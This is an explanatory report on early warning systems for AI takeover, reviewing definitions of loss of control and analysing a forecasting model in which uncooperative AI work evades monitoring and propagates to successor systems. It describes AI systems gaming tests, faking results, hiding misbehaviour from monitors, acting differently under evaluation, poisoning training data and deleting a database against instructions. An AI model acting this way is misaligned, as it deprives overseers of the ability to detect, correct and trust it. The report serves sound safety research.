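# Early warning systems for AI takeover: what a reliable tracker would need and how it could guide decisions

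## What an early warning system for AI takeover would do

An early warning system for AI takeover would tell governments, AI companies and the public whether AI development is on a path that keeps people in control, early enough for them to change course. Nobody has built one. Researchers have proposed several parts of such a system, and AI companies already run something similar to one of these parts for their own purposes, but there is little agreement on what the system should measure or what exactly it should warn about.

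Worry about AI takeover is about as old as computing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Recent progress has revived the worry. Developers now sell AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, and use AI to do part of the work of building the next generation of AI.

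### Loss of control and takeover

Loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. AI takeover is the extreme and lasting form of it, in which AI systems rather than people determine the outcome. For example, if an agent keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop, and someone shuts it down ten minutes later, the user lost control for those ten minutes, but no takeover occurred.

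Laws, reports and companies use the term "loss of control" to mean different things. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report used a much narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) applied both definitions to real cases. In one, an AI system cheated to get a high score on a test. In another, a coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Both cases arguably count as loss of control under the EU wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but neither meets the Safety Report's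 definition, because people easily regained control.

The Safety Report's 2026 edition changed the wording to require that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". A disaster that people could reverse only with ruinous losses therefore counts as a loss of control, a point Stix and colleagues had found ambiguous. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also separates extremely costly cases from impossible ones, and argues that cases where control cannot be regained call for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack.

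Other definitions are broader still. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from public evidence, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it would cover a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed company policies and found that they vary too. Meta's policy focuses on failures in its ability to understand and oversee its systems, while Google DeepMind's focuses on models that could undermine human control. xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

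Chin and colleagues make the deeper criticism that hardly anyone in this debate defines control itself. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and they have been losing it in small ways for a long time. This may well be the right account of the word, but it is less useful for designing an alarm, because an alarm triggered by those small losses would have been sounding for decades and would give no new information.

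Stix and colleagues' answer is to sort cases by degree. They read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, found 40 scenarios that at least one of four prominent definitions could reasonably cover, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They placed these on two scales: severity, which is how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From this they drew three degrees:

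- **Deviation**: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control**: an event that does great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: an event that is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard case.

Stix and colleagues set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the threshold above which US homeland security officials treat a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation.

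The study's vocabulary is more useful than its numbers. It uses the same estimate of economic cost as a proxy for both scales, so its chart is in effect a single line from low to high cost. It never measures persistence separately, although persistence determines whether humanity gets a second try. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so none of them counts as deviation, the class that would presumably include the wiped database and the cheating on tests. Stix and colleagues acknowledge much of this and call their boundaries inexact.

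Takeover mostly overlaps with strict loss of control, but not entirely. AI systems could end up permanently deciding everything that matters while people go on living, perhaps comfortably. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, but a warning system for takeover has to cover it. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. The early warning proposals aim mainly at the active kind.

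An alarm based on the broadest definitions should already be sounding, while one based on the narrowest might sound only when it is too late to act. Stix and colleagues worry both that officials will raise false alarms over minor failures and that they will miss the early signs of a serious one.

### The parts of a warning system

Disaster management has a standard account of what a warning system is. UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, names four parts:

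1. Knowledge of the risk, from systematic data and assessment.
2. Detection, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard and its possible consequences.
3. Communication, by an official source, of "authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable warnings".
4. Preparedness, at every level, to respond to the warning.

If any one of the four parts fails, or they are poorly coordinated, the whole system can fail. An accurate flood forecast doesn't help a village that never receives it or has no high ground to go to. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses the same four parts in its campaign to bring warnings of dangerous weather to everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. Even for storms and floods, this work is far from done. Only half of the world's countries report having adequate systems for warning of several hazards, and only 67% of WMO's members report warning services that run around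 the clock.

A household smoke alarm illustrates four more terms. The alarm sounds when the smoke reaches a set density, its *threshold*. The *lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the point after which action no longer helps. In a house fire, that is the time between the alarm and the moment when the stairs become impassable. If a fire starts behind a closed door and the alarm stays silent, that is a *missed warning*. An alarm set off by burnt toast is a *false alarm*.

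These quantities trade off against each other. A more sensitive smoke alarm gives a longer lead time but goes off more often for toast. After enough false alarms, somebody takes the battery out, and the alarm then misses a real fire. Without a better sensor, the owner can only choose between more false alarms and more missed fires.

A false alarm about AI takeover is a warning given when development is in fact on a safe path. It would be much harder to recognise than a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast. If a government halted AI development after a warning and no disaster followed, some people would conclude that the halt had worked and others that the danger had never existed, and the outcome would be consistent with both views. A missed warning would also be worse than a smoke alarm failing to sound, because households can learn from their own and their neighbours' fires, but a takeover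 is by definition irreversible, so people could not adjust the warning system afterwards.

### Why people want one

The main argument for building such a system is that people who don't know how hard advanced AI is to control may do too little or too much about it. If it is hard to control, they will probably do too little, because strong measures are expensive and the case for them looks unproven. They may also pause or stop development when AI is in fact easy to control, and give up much of what it could bring to medicine, science and education without making anyone safer. Not knowing also makes agreement harder, since each side can point to the error it fears more.

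David Johnston argues, as part of a forecasting model published in July 2026 by the AI research group EleutherAI, that if people knew with some precision which path they were on, they could take measures strong enough to stay safe without going further than necessary. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for policymakers, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

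Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement is about how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. At least some of this can be measured, which is why a warning system might help.

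Johnston also argues that to have the option of halting AI development completely, a society must concentrate an enormous amount of power in a regulator, which is itself dangerous. Sharing information about where development is heading doesn't require this. Anyone can do it, and well-informed people everywhere can act on the information in their own sphere. For example, engineers might choose other employers, and voters might elect other governments. Johnston therefore thinks a warning system could complement central control and even partly replace it.

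Better information seems to be only part of what is needed. A few companies hold most of the raw evidence, and obtaining it may take legal force. Even well-informed people, each deciding separately, might not bring about a slowdown if one became necessary. The case for a warning system also assumes that the system is usually right. If it wrongly reported a safe path, it would give people a respectable reason to do too little, and they might be better off aware of their ignorance. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of Stix and colleagues' study, makes the related point that muddled definitions can lead people to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises.

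### What governments lack

In July 2025 the policy research organisation RAND examined how ready governments were for an emergency of this kind. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found gaps in all four parts that the UN lists.

Governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control, and experts had no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it, how safeguards would interact with those capabilities, or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on developers testing their own models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Somani and colleagues saw two further gaps in detection. A model may behave differently in tests than in use, and once a developer has released a model openly, others can modify and run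 it with hardly any oversight.

The companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might fail altogether if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers start with a shared definition of loss of control and a set of criteria for detecting it. They also suggested that governments track computing resources, consider requiring incident reports, and protect employees who raise concerns.

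California has since enacted a law, Senate Bill 53, which counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. But detection has arguably become harder. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists loss-of-control risk assessment as research to be done. Gruetzemacher finds that the literature deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, which leaves the fourth part, the capacity to respond, as the most neglected.

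### Three designs and their critics

There are three main proposals for filling the gap. The first is to forecast the outcome, as the EleutherAI model does. It treats the AI work that goes into building new AI as a contest between work that supports human oversight and work that undermines it, and calculates which is likely to prevail. The second is to watch for indicators, such as deceptive or self-preserving behaviour, and raise a warning level as documented cases accumulate. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lays out such a scale. The third is to use capability thresholds, as AI companies already do. These are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

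These designs can give conflicting results for the same model. A very capable system that has never misbehaved would cross a capability threshold without triggering the indicators, and a clumsy system that lies constantly would do the reverse. Sceptics doubt that anyone should rely on any of the three, mainly because an AI system capable enough to take over might also be able to hide the signs.

Much of the dispute is about whether people can measure AI misbehaviour at all. The forecast and the indicators both depend on such measurement, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. An accurate warning could still come too late if AI systems improve faster than auditors and governments can respond. It is also unclear whether a timely warning would change any decision, since heeding it could make a company lose its lead or a country lose its advantage. Somebody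 also has to run the system and persuade the rest of the world to believe it. AI companies have the best access to the evidence, but also the strongest motive to interpret it favourably. People might trust outsiders more, but outsiders often cannot see the evidence.

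## The case for forecasting: a model of cooperative and uncooperative AI work

The forecast is the most ambitious of the three designs because it has to show where AI development is heading, not just how things stand now. Johnston argues that any early warning system needs one. If auditors found that AI systems misbehave in 2% of their work, they couldn't tell from that number alone whether the rate would stay there for decades as a nuisance or rise steeply. A smoke alarm has the same problem in principle, but people have seen enough fires to know what a given density of smoke usually means, so its makers could build the forecast into the threshold. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so an early warning system for one needs an explicit forecast.

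The outcome also depends on quantities that have opposing effects. More advanced AI will be better at both evading monitors and building them, and whether it helps to build them depends on how earlier generations turned out. People already rely on AI to keep up with overseeing AI. If they fall behind, they lose that help and may never catch up. Johnston thinks verbal argument can't resolve a contest like this, and he knows of no earlier attempt to quantify it.

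EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the model, gives a more practical reason for forecasting. Every month brings new reports of AI systems scheming or gaming their tests, and careful observers struggle to know how worried to be about each one. With a model, they can update a parameter and see how far the forecast moves. EleutherAI argues that loss of control is not too complicated to model, since epidemic curves, climate energy balances and bank stress tests all reduce complicated systems to a few variables that can guide decisions.

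The comparison with epidemiology is a bit generous, because epidemiologists can fit their models to many past epidemics and there is no equivalent record for AI takeover. Still, this seems to be a reason to treat the forecast as tentative rather than to do without one, because a government that refuses to forecast will still act on some guess about where things are heading.

### What counts as uncooperative work

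Johnston models whether the AI that builds the next generation of AI stays mostly cooperative with human oversight, not whether advanced AI turns out well overall. He avoids the word "misaligned" because people use it in so many senses.

AI work is uncooperative, in his definition, if it meets two conditions:

1. Sufficiently mature audits, applied later to the same unchanged model in the same setting, would flag it as misbehaviour.
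2. It tends to make successor systems whose work also meets both conditions.

Cooperative work is the mirror image. Later audits would not flag it, and it tends to produce successors that behave the same way.

For example, suppose a company asks an AI agent to write tests that check the agent's successor for dishonesty. If the agent deliberately writes tests that a dishonest successor would pass, its work meets both conditions. If it instead claims to have run a test that it skipped, later audits would flag the lie, but the lie may not affect the next model. In that case, the agent has misbehaved, but its work is not uncooperative in the strict sense.

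Johnston classifies individual tasks, rather than whole models, as cooperative or uncooperative. A model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks does not fit either class, and forcing it into one would discard the 5% figure. The uncooperative share, q_u, is therefore the fraction of all AI work on building new AI that is uncooperative.

The definition relies on future auditors, which avoids a long argument about what good behaviour is. Johnston describes it as a proxy for behaviour that developers would object to if they had perfect coverage and better judgement than they have now. The proxy depends on audits continuing to improve, because if they stopped improving, "uncooperative" would cover only the behaviour that the best audits so far could catch.

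### The moving parts

EleutherAI's model has two pools of AI work, cooperative and uncooperative, plus human work. Johnston measures all three by how much they contribute to progress. He defines parity as the point where AI work equals human work, so that removing the AI would roughly halve the speed of AI development. He estimates that AI currently speeds up human developers by about 20%, which makes human work about five times AI work. The model holds human work fixed at its present amount, H_0, while total AI work, A, grows, so the human share of the work shrinks.

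People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, which Johnston calls *leakage*. A developer might reward a model for finishing tasks and so teach it to fake results. A system that usually behaves well might also apply the wrong lesson from its training to a new kind of work.

Uncooperative AI can also pass its tendencies on to later systems, which is called *self-propagation*. This can happen unintentionally, because new training pipelines inherit a great deal from old ones and a bad habit can survive if nobody removes it. It can also be deliberate, as when an AI system shapes its successor's training to preserve its own aims.

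Monitoring, Johnston's term for the accumulated audits, filters, corrected training data and repairs, works against both. People and cooperative AI both add to it. Evasion makes monitoring less effective. Some evasion is deliberate work by uncooperative AI to avoid detection. The rest builds up without any such effort, because an AI system that runs a whole research project is harder to check than an assistant that does a few well-defined tasks. *Observability* is the fraction of existing misbehaviour that monitoring catches, and it depends on whether there is more accumulated monitoring or evasion.

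Johnston splits the problems that monitors have caught into those that developers have only documented and those they have fixed. Only the fixed ones limit the uncooperative pool. Some fixes eliminate the uncooperative work, as when a filter blocks an AI system's output. Others redirect it, as when retraining corrects a model's behavior without making it less capable.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value today |
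|---|---|---|
| q_u, q_c | Uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI work, which add up to 1 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| q_h | Human work relative to AI work, H_0 / A | 5 |
| k_hu, k_cu | Leakage from human work and from cooperative AI work | 0.062 each |
| k_uu | Self-propagation of uncooperative work, relative to that of cooperative work | 1 |
| b, s | Stocks of problems that developers have documented but not fixed (b) and have fixed (s) | |
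| e | Stock of evasion, deliberate or not | |
| O_obs | Observability, the fraction of misbehaviour that monitoring catches | 0.5 |
| O_fix | Fixed fraction, the part of misbehaviour that fixes actually stop | 0.28 |
| ρ | Rate at which documented problems become fixed ones | 1.27 |
| δ | Fraction of the caught work that fixes destroy instead of redirecting | 0.7 |
| γ | Turnover, or how fast new systems replace old ones relative to growth | 1.75 |
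| c_m | Monitoring that a unit of cooperative work produces | about 1 |
| c_0 | Evasion that arises by itself with each unit of AI growth | about 1 |
| a_EM | Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 |
| a_AH | Advantage of AI over people at building monitoring | 1 |

Several of these values rest on weak evidence, and some on little more than judgement.

### The equations

Uncooperative production before any fixes, G_u, is leakage from cooperative AI, plus leakage from people, plus self-propagation:

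G_u = k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u

Fixes stop a fraction O_fix of this. The remainder is the uncooperative part of new production:

F_u = (1 − O_fix) G_u

Cooperative production is what cooperative AI and people make, minus what leaks, plus the caught work that fixes redirect:

F_c = (1 − k_cu) q_c + (1 − k_hu) q_h + (1 − δ) O_fix G_u

Total new production is the sum of the two, F = F_c + F_u. The uncooperative share then changes as follows, where the prime means "change per unit of AI growth":

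q_u′ = γ (F_u / F − q_u)

The uncooperative pool's share of existing AI work moves towards its share of new production. If the pool makes up 5% of existing work, its share rises when it takes 8% of new production and falls when it takes 3%.

Observability and the fixed fraction come from the three stocks:

O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

O_fix = s / (b + s + e)

The stocks have equations of their own:

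b′ = F_m / F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = F_e / F − e

Here F_m is the production of monitoring and F_e is the production of evasion:

F_m = c_m (q_c + q_h / a_AH)

F_e = c_0 F + a_EM c_m q_u

New problems enter the documented stock, and developers move them to the fixed stock at rate ρ. The last term in each stock equation is dilution, meaning that the same monitoring covers a smaller share of AI work as the total grows. When the documented and fixed stocks are steady, fixed problems make up ρ / (1 + ρ) of the problems monitors have caught, or 56% at the central value. With observability at 0.5, the fixed fraction is therefore 0.28.

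### Why takeoff speed cancels out

Forecasters disagree widely about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI will improve once it does much of the work of improving itself. Johnston avoids this dispute by measuring time by growth in AI work instead of by the calendar. The measure is σ = ln(A / A_0), where A is the amount of AI work and A_0 is the amount today. It increases by about 0.69 each time AI work doubles.

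To see why this helps, suppose AI work grows at some overall speed Λ, which may change from day to day. Uncooperative work then grows by Λ A F_u per unit of time and total AI work by Λ A F, so the uncooperative share changes at a rate of Λ (F_u − q_u F). The clock advances at a rate of Λ F. Dividing the share's rate by the clock's rate cancels Λ and leaves F_u / F − q_u. The share therefore follows the same path in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, and only the time it takes differs.

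The turnover rate γ multiplies this result because developers retire old systems as well as adding new ones, which changes the make-up of the pool faster than growth alone would. The turnover rate affects how quickly the share changes, but not its final value.

The cancellation depends on oversight speeding up whenever AI does. Johnston's fix rate ρ is the time AI work takes to double, about five months, divided by the time in which fixes halve a known kind of misbehaviour, about four months. He holds this ratio constant, but if AI growth became twice as fast while auditors, engineers and regulators kept their present pace, ρ would halve. With observability still at 0.5, the fraction fixed would fall from 0.28 to about 0.19 (this report's calculation). A faster takeoff would then be more dangerous both because less misbehaviour would be fixed and because there would be less time to react.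 Johnston acknowledges the general point for turnover, which might not keep pace with AI growth if human-paced steps limit how fast developers can replace their systems.

### A worked example

Johnston says that AI systems handled the derivations and the code, so the published equations are worth checking by hand. The figures in this example come from evaluating those equations at the central values. The first column of the table shows today's situation, with five times as much human work as AI work. The other two columns keep the uncooperative share at 5% and the fixed fraction at 0.28, but reduce human work first to the same amount as AI work and then to zero.

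| | Human work 5 × AI work | Parity | No human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage (k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h) | 0.369 | 0.121 | 0.059 |
| Self-propagation (k_uu q_u) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Uncooperative production before fixes (G_u) | 0.419 | 0.171 | 0.109 |
| Uncooperative production after fixes (F_u) | 0.302 | 0.123 | 0.078 |
| Total new production (F) | 5.918 | 1.967 | 0.979 |
| Uncooperative share of new production (F_u / F) | 5.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |

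Today the uncooperative pool makes up 5% of AI work and takes 5.1% of new production, so its share barely moves, because Johnston chose the leakage rate to keep it roughly steady. The example then shows how that share changes as human work becomes less important. Leakage is about 6% of both human work and cooperative AI work, so replacing one with the other barely changes leakage as a proportion of the total. But self-propagation, before fixes, rises from under 1% of new production while people do most of the work to about 5%. After fixes, the pool then takes 8.0% of new production while making up only 5% of existing work, so its share climbs.

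A larger pool also propagates more. When the pool's share reaches 10%, it takes 11.6% of new production, so its share is still rising, though the gap between the two percentages is closing. With observability held at 0.5, the share settles at about 16%.

Observability would not stay at 0.5, however, because a larger uncooperative pool produces more evasion and leaves a smaller cooperative pool to build monitoring. Once human work has become negligible and the stocks have settled, the equations reduce to:

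O_obs = q_c / (q_c + (c_0 / c_m) F + a_EM q_u)

The first term in the denominator is monitoring, the second is evasion that arises by itself, and the third is deliberate evasion. The ratio c_0 / c_m is about 1.01 at the central values. If the uncooperative share is 25%, the three terms are 0.75, 0.97 and 0.50, and observability falls to about 0.34. This lowers the fixed fraction from 0.28 to about 0.19, so more uncooperative work gets through. Solving this together with the equation for the share gives a resting point of about 25%, which matches the figure EleutherAI publishes for its central path. Roughly nine percentage points of that share come from evasion making monitoring less effective.

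### Two asymmetries

Johnston's equations treat the two pools mostly alike, with two differences. Leakage runs only from people and cooperative AI into the uncooperative pool. Fixes suppress uncooperative work, but nothing removes cooperative work.

He argues that leakage runs one way because neglect makes AI systems less cooperative. If nobody attends to how the next model behaves, it may well develop a habit of getting around oversight, because doing so often helps it finish a task. An AI system trying to build a deceptive successor seems much less likely to produce an honest one by mistake.

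This seems right in most cases, although uncooperative systems might be clumsy too. An AI system trying to pass its aims to its successor faces its own version of the alignment problem, and it could fail. Such a failure might look like the case in Johnston's appendix, where an attacker poisons a dataset and the next model misbehaves in a few of its responses, but those responses do not corrupt the model after it. The error led to a weaker sort of misbehaviour rather than to cooperation.

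The direction of leakage matters little as long as suppression works. If uncooperative work leaked back into the cooperative pool at the same rate of 0.062, the uncooperative share would settle at about 13% instead of 16%, with observability held at 0.5 and no human work (arithmetic). Without suppression, two-way leakage would take the share to 50%, while one-way leakage would take it to 100%, however low the leakage rate (arithmetic). One-way leakage would add a few more uncooperative systems each generation, and nothing would remove them. At the central values, then, only fixing misbehaviour keeps a small, steady leak from eventually leading to a takeover.

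While cooperative work is 95% of the total, it is reasonable to assume that it suppresses uncooperative work and not the reverse, because the uncooperative work is too small and scattered to suppress anything. Johnston also doubts that AIs doing accidentally uncooperative work would form a coherent team, though he concedes that they could if uncooperative work became about as common as cooperative work.

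### Should self-propagation equal 1?

Setting k_uu at 1 means that, before leakage and fixes, a unit of uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as a unit of cooperative work does. This choice strongly affects the results. If uncooperative work did not reproduce itself, the central leakage rate could raise its share to at most about 5%, so a bad outcome requires uncooperative behaviour to compound.

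Johnston gives three reasons for the value and calls none of them decisive. One is a prior that the two rates are probably of similar size, since both describe AI work passing on its traits. Another is that developers build each training pipeline largely out of the last one, so good and bad behaviour should both persist at roughly their current levels.

The momentum argument is reasonable for habits that persist through tools, data and conventions. But Johnston also says that today's misbehaviour mostly does not propagate itself, and he calibrates the model as if all of it did because he expects this to change. The value of 1 therefore reflects his expectation rather than anything he has observed. The evidence available when he wrote suggested a lower value for one channel, self-replication. He cites RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, for the view that the models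 of the time could not replicate on their own in the wild, although he adds that this may not be the most important channel.

Johnston's remaining reason, meant for the long run, is the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. If people divide into 99 such groups and each does as well as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence. Johnston applies this to self-propagation. If uncooperative AI finds a good way to turn resources into successors, cooperative AI can copy it.

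Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not the other way round. For instance, working mainly with partners who share one's values helps only if there are enough of them. This suggests that uncooperative work should not do better than cooperative work as long as cooperative work is the large majority. But the argument gives no reason why uncooperative work shouldn't do worse, so it supports 1 as a ceiling, not as the best guess Johnston needs.

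There are also reasons to doubt the ceiling. Christiano writes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", though he thinks it is a good enough approximation to reason with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build AI that is both smart and aligned, in which case they can't copy the strategy of building very smart AI. Johnston's model accounts for some of this separately, as leakage, but it doesn't cover other items on the list. For example, unaligned AI might coordinate more easily, or might use ruthless methods that people refuse to use. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai added that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

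The cooperative pool may also gain less from copying the other side's methods. Johnston mentions that uncooperative AI might exploit cooperative work, since poisoning someone else's training data takes much less effort than producing the work oneself. A small uncooperative pool has a lot of cooperative work to capture this way. The cooperative pool could copy the method exactly and gain almost nothing, because there is so little uncooperative work to capture. On the other hand, uncooperative AI has to operate covertly and gets less help from people, which should slow it down.

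Experiments so far show that traits can pass from one AI system to another, but they don't yield a rate:

- Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that a later, well-behaved agent carried out a goal passed on by a misaligned one in 58% of runs when the experimenters had spelled out the goal, and in 18% when they had supplied only values.
- Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through unrelated data. A student trained on number sequences from a teacher that had instructions to love cats may start to love cats as well.
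- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up a related trait as well as the teacher's own, so the copy may not be faithful.
- *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes training ordinary models on a misaligned model's statements about itself. They became misaligned at slightly higher rates than the model that had produced the statements.

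The last result is the closest to a reproduction rate of 1, but the researchers trained the new models directly on the misaligned model's output. In real development, that output would be a small part of a very large training mixture, and developers would be trying to filter it out. The scope of subliminal learning is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, subliminal learning might matter much less in other kinds of training.

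Assuming a constant rate may be a bigger problem than the particular value chosen. Suppose half of the uncooperative pool reproduces at a rate of 0.5 and the other half at 1.5, for an average of 1. Ignoring leakage and fixes, the faster group makes up 75% of the pool after one generation, and the average rises to 1.25. After two generations, the faster group makes up 90% and the average is 1.4. Johnston describes this effect in an appendix and suggests splitting each pool into several grades, but he has little data to set the extra parameters.

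Selection by developers could push in the same direction. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), a model's measured performance determines how much it contributes to the next generation. If hiding misbehaviour improves that measurement, the models that hide it best contribute the most. Dan Hendrycks has argued more generally that natural selection will favour uncooperative AI, which Johnston treats as an open question. A value of 1 is a defensible starting point, but the evidence from today's systems suggests a lower value, and the selection arguments suggest one that rises over time. A forecast that holds it at 1 throughout could therefore be too pessimistic about the near future and too optimistic about later years.

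### What the model leaves out

In EleutherAI's model, Johnston assumes no policy responses, so companies and governments keep spending the same proportion of effort on safety whatever they observe. This is partly a strength for a warning system, because a useful warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. But it makes the later part of a bad path hard to believe. A company that found 15% of its AI work sabotaged would presumably move staff and computing power from building AI to repairing it, which the model cannot represent.

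The model also leaves out open conflict. Uncooperative AI can hide from cooperative AI and reproduce, but it can't attack the cooperative pool or take it over. The model also assumes that the cooperative pool always has enough capacity to fix what it finds. Both omissions are harmless when uncooperative work is 5% of the total but serious when it is 40%. Johnston therefore trusts the model only while cooperative work is in a large majority, and he treats any uncooperative share above 10% as high-risk. The resting points of 16% and 25% are both above that threshold, so they are better evidence that the central path leaves the safe region than that it would stop at either figure.

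The model assumes that fixes never disrupt cooperative work by mistake. In practice they would, and they could do so often because most AI work is cooperative. If fixes wrongly disrupted just 2% of cooperative work, that would be 1.9% of all AI work, more than the 1.4% that is uncooperative work they stop at today's central values (arithmetic). The model therefore understates the drawbacks of stricter monitoring, and Johnston says this makes it poorly suited to estimating the drawbacks of control.

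Johnston also holds the leakage rate constant. More capable systems will probably pursue broader goals on their own, and broader goals conflict with more rules. For example, an AI system that has to increase a company's market share has more reasons to break the law than one that has to do well on a set of tests, which has few. Johnston acknowledges this but keeps the rate fixed, partly because his estimates of misbehaviour come from tests that already include conflicting incentives. The central path is smooth largely because he holds the parameters constant, and a sudden jump in leakage would produce a sudden failure.

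The model also assumes that people can stop only the misbehaviour they have observed. This makes it too pessimistic, because some control methods limit what an AI system can do without anyone having to catch it misbehaving. The model is too narrow as well, because it covers only misbehaviour that the leading AI companies measure in their own systems. It misses uncooperative AI from elsewhere, such as AI that criminals or armies use for cyberattacks.

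## What the model predicts and how uncertain it is

If AI companies continue their current practices, the uncooperative share in EleutherAI's model settles at about 25%, well above the 10% threshold for high risk, which Johnston calls somewhat arbitrary. How worrying this is depends on the inputs. A few are based on measurements, though mostly of something slightly different from what the model needs, and the rest are guesses. Johnston puts little weight on the outputs as predictions.

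### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Central value | Range | Basis | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | 1–5% | OpenAI's monitoring of live traffic and Google DeepMind's simulated sabotage tests | Measured, but mostly outside real AI development |
| Observability | 50% | 30–90% | Experiments with agents hiding side tasks, and detection rates in cybersecurity | Borrowed from other settings |
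| Fix rate | 1.27 | 1.1–2.0 | Falling audit scores in five Anthropic model cards | Measured trend, converted using the doubling time |
| Doubling time of AI work | 5 months | 3–7 months | Growth in revenue, computing power and algorithmic efficiency | A value between two rough proxies |
| Evasion advantage | 2 | 0.7–5.5 in the simulations | An argument about effort | Guess |
| Self-propagation | 1 | 0.85–1.35 in the simulations | Theoretical arguments | Guess |
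| Leakage | 0.062 | 0.006–0.95 in the simulations | Calculated from the other inputs | No independent evidence |

The 2.5% is the best supported of these numbers, but it also has problems. Most of OpenAI's traffic is unrelated to building AI. Google DeepMind's tests include deliberate incentives to misbehave, which probably raises the rate. But models seem to cheat more on hard problems, which are common in AI development. Johnston doesn't adjust for either bias.

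Nobody has measured observability in AI development. In the experiments Johnston relies on, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of agents that were hiding a side task, depending partly on whether the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. He sets observability at 50% both for today and for the long run because he supposes, without direct evidence, that AI development has been going on long enough for monitoring and evasion to balance.

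The true uncooperative share of 5% is 2.5% divided by 50%. With the most extreme values Johnston considers, including a pessimistic reading of Anthropic's audits, the same division gives a range of 1% to 67%.

The fix rate comes from the model cards that Anthropic publishes with each new model. In them, Anthropic uses Petri, an automated auditing tool, to score several models for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. On any one version of the audit, newer models score lower, and the gap between their scores and the minimum of 1 halves about every four months. But the scores don't measure how often models misbehave, and they come from a company's tests of its own models. The improvement may also partly reflect how quickly developers learn to pass a particular audit.

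The doubling time lies between the values suggested by two proxies. Revenue growth suggests about seven months, while growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency suggests three to three and a half. A three-month doubling time would lower the fix rate to about 0.76, which, with leakage unchanged, is just low enough for the central path to end in takeover (arithmetic).

The evasion advantage has the weakest basis. Johnston argues that an uncooperative AI system may lose everything if caught, while a single missed detection matters much less to the cooperative side, so uncooperative AI will probably put more effort into the contest. This supports a value above 1, but he admits he has no strong reason to choose 2 or rule out 10, though he considers 100 very unlikely. With a value of 10, the central path ends in takeover (arithmetic).

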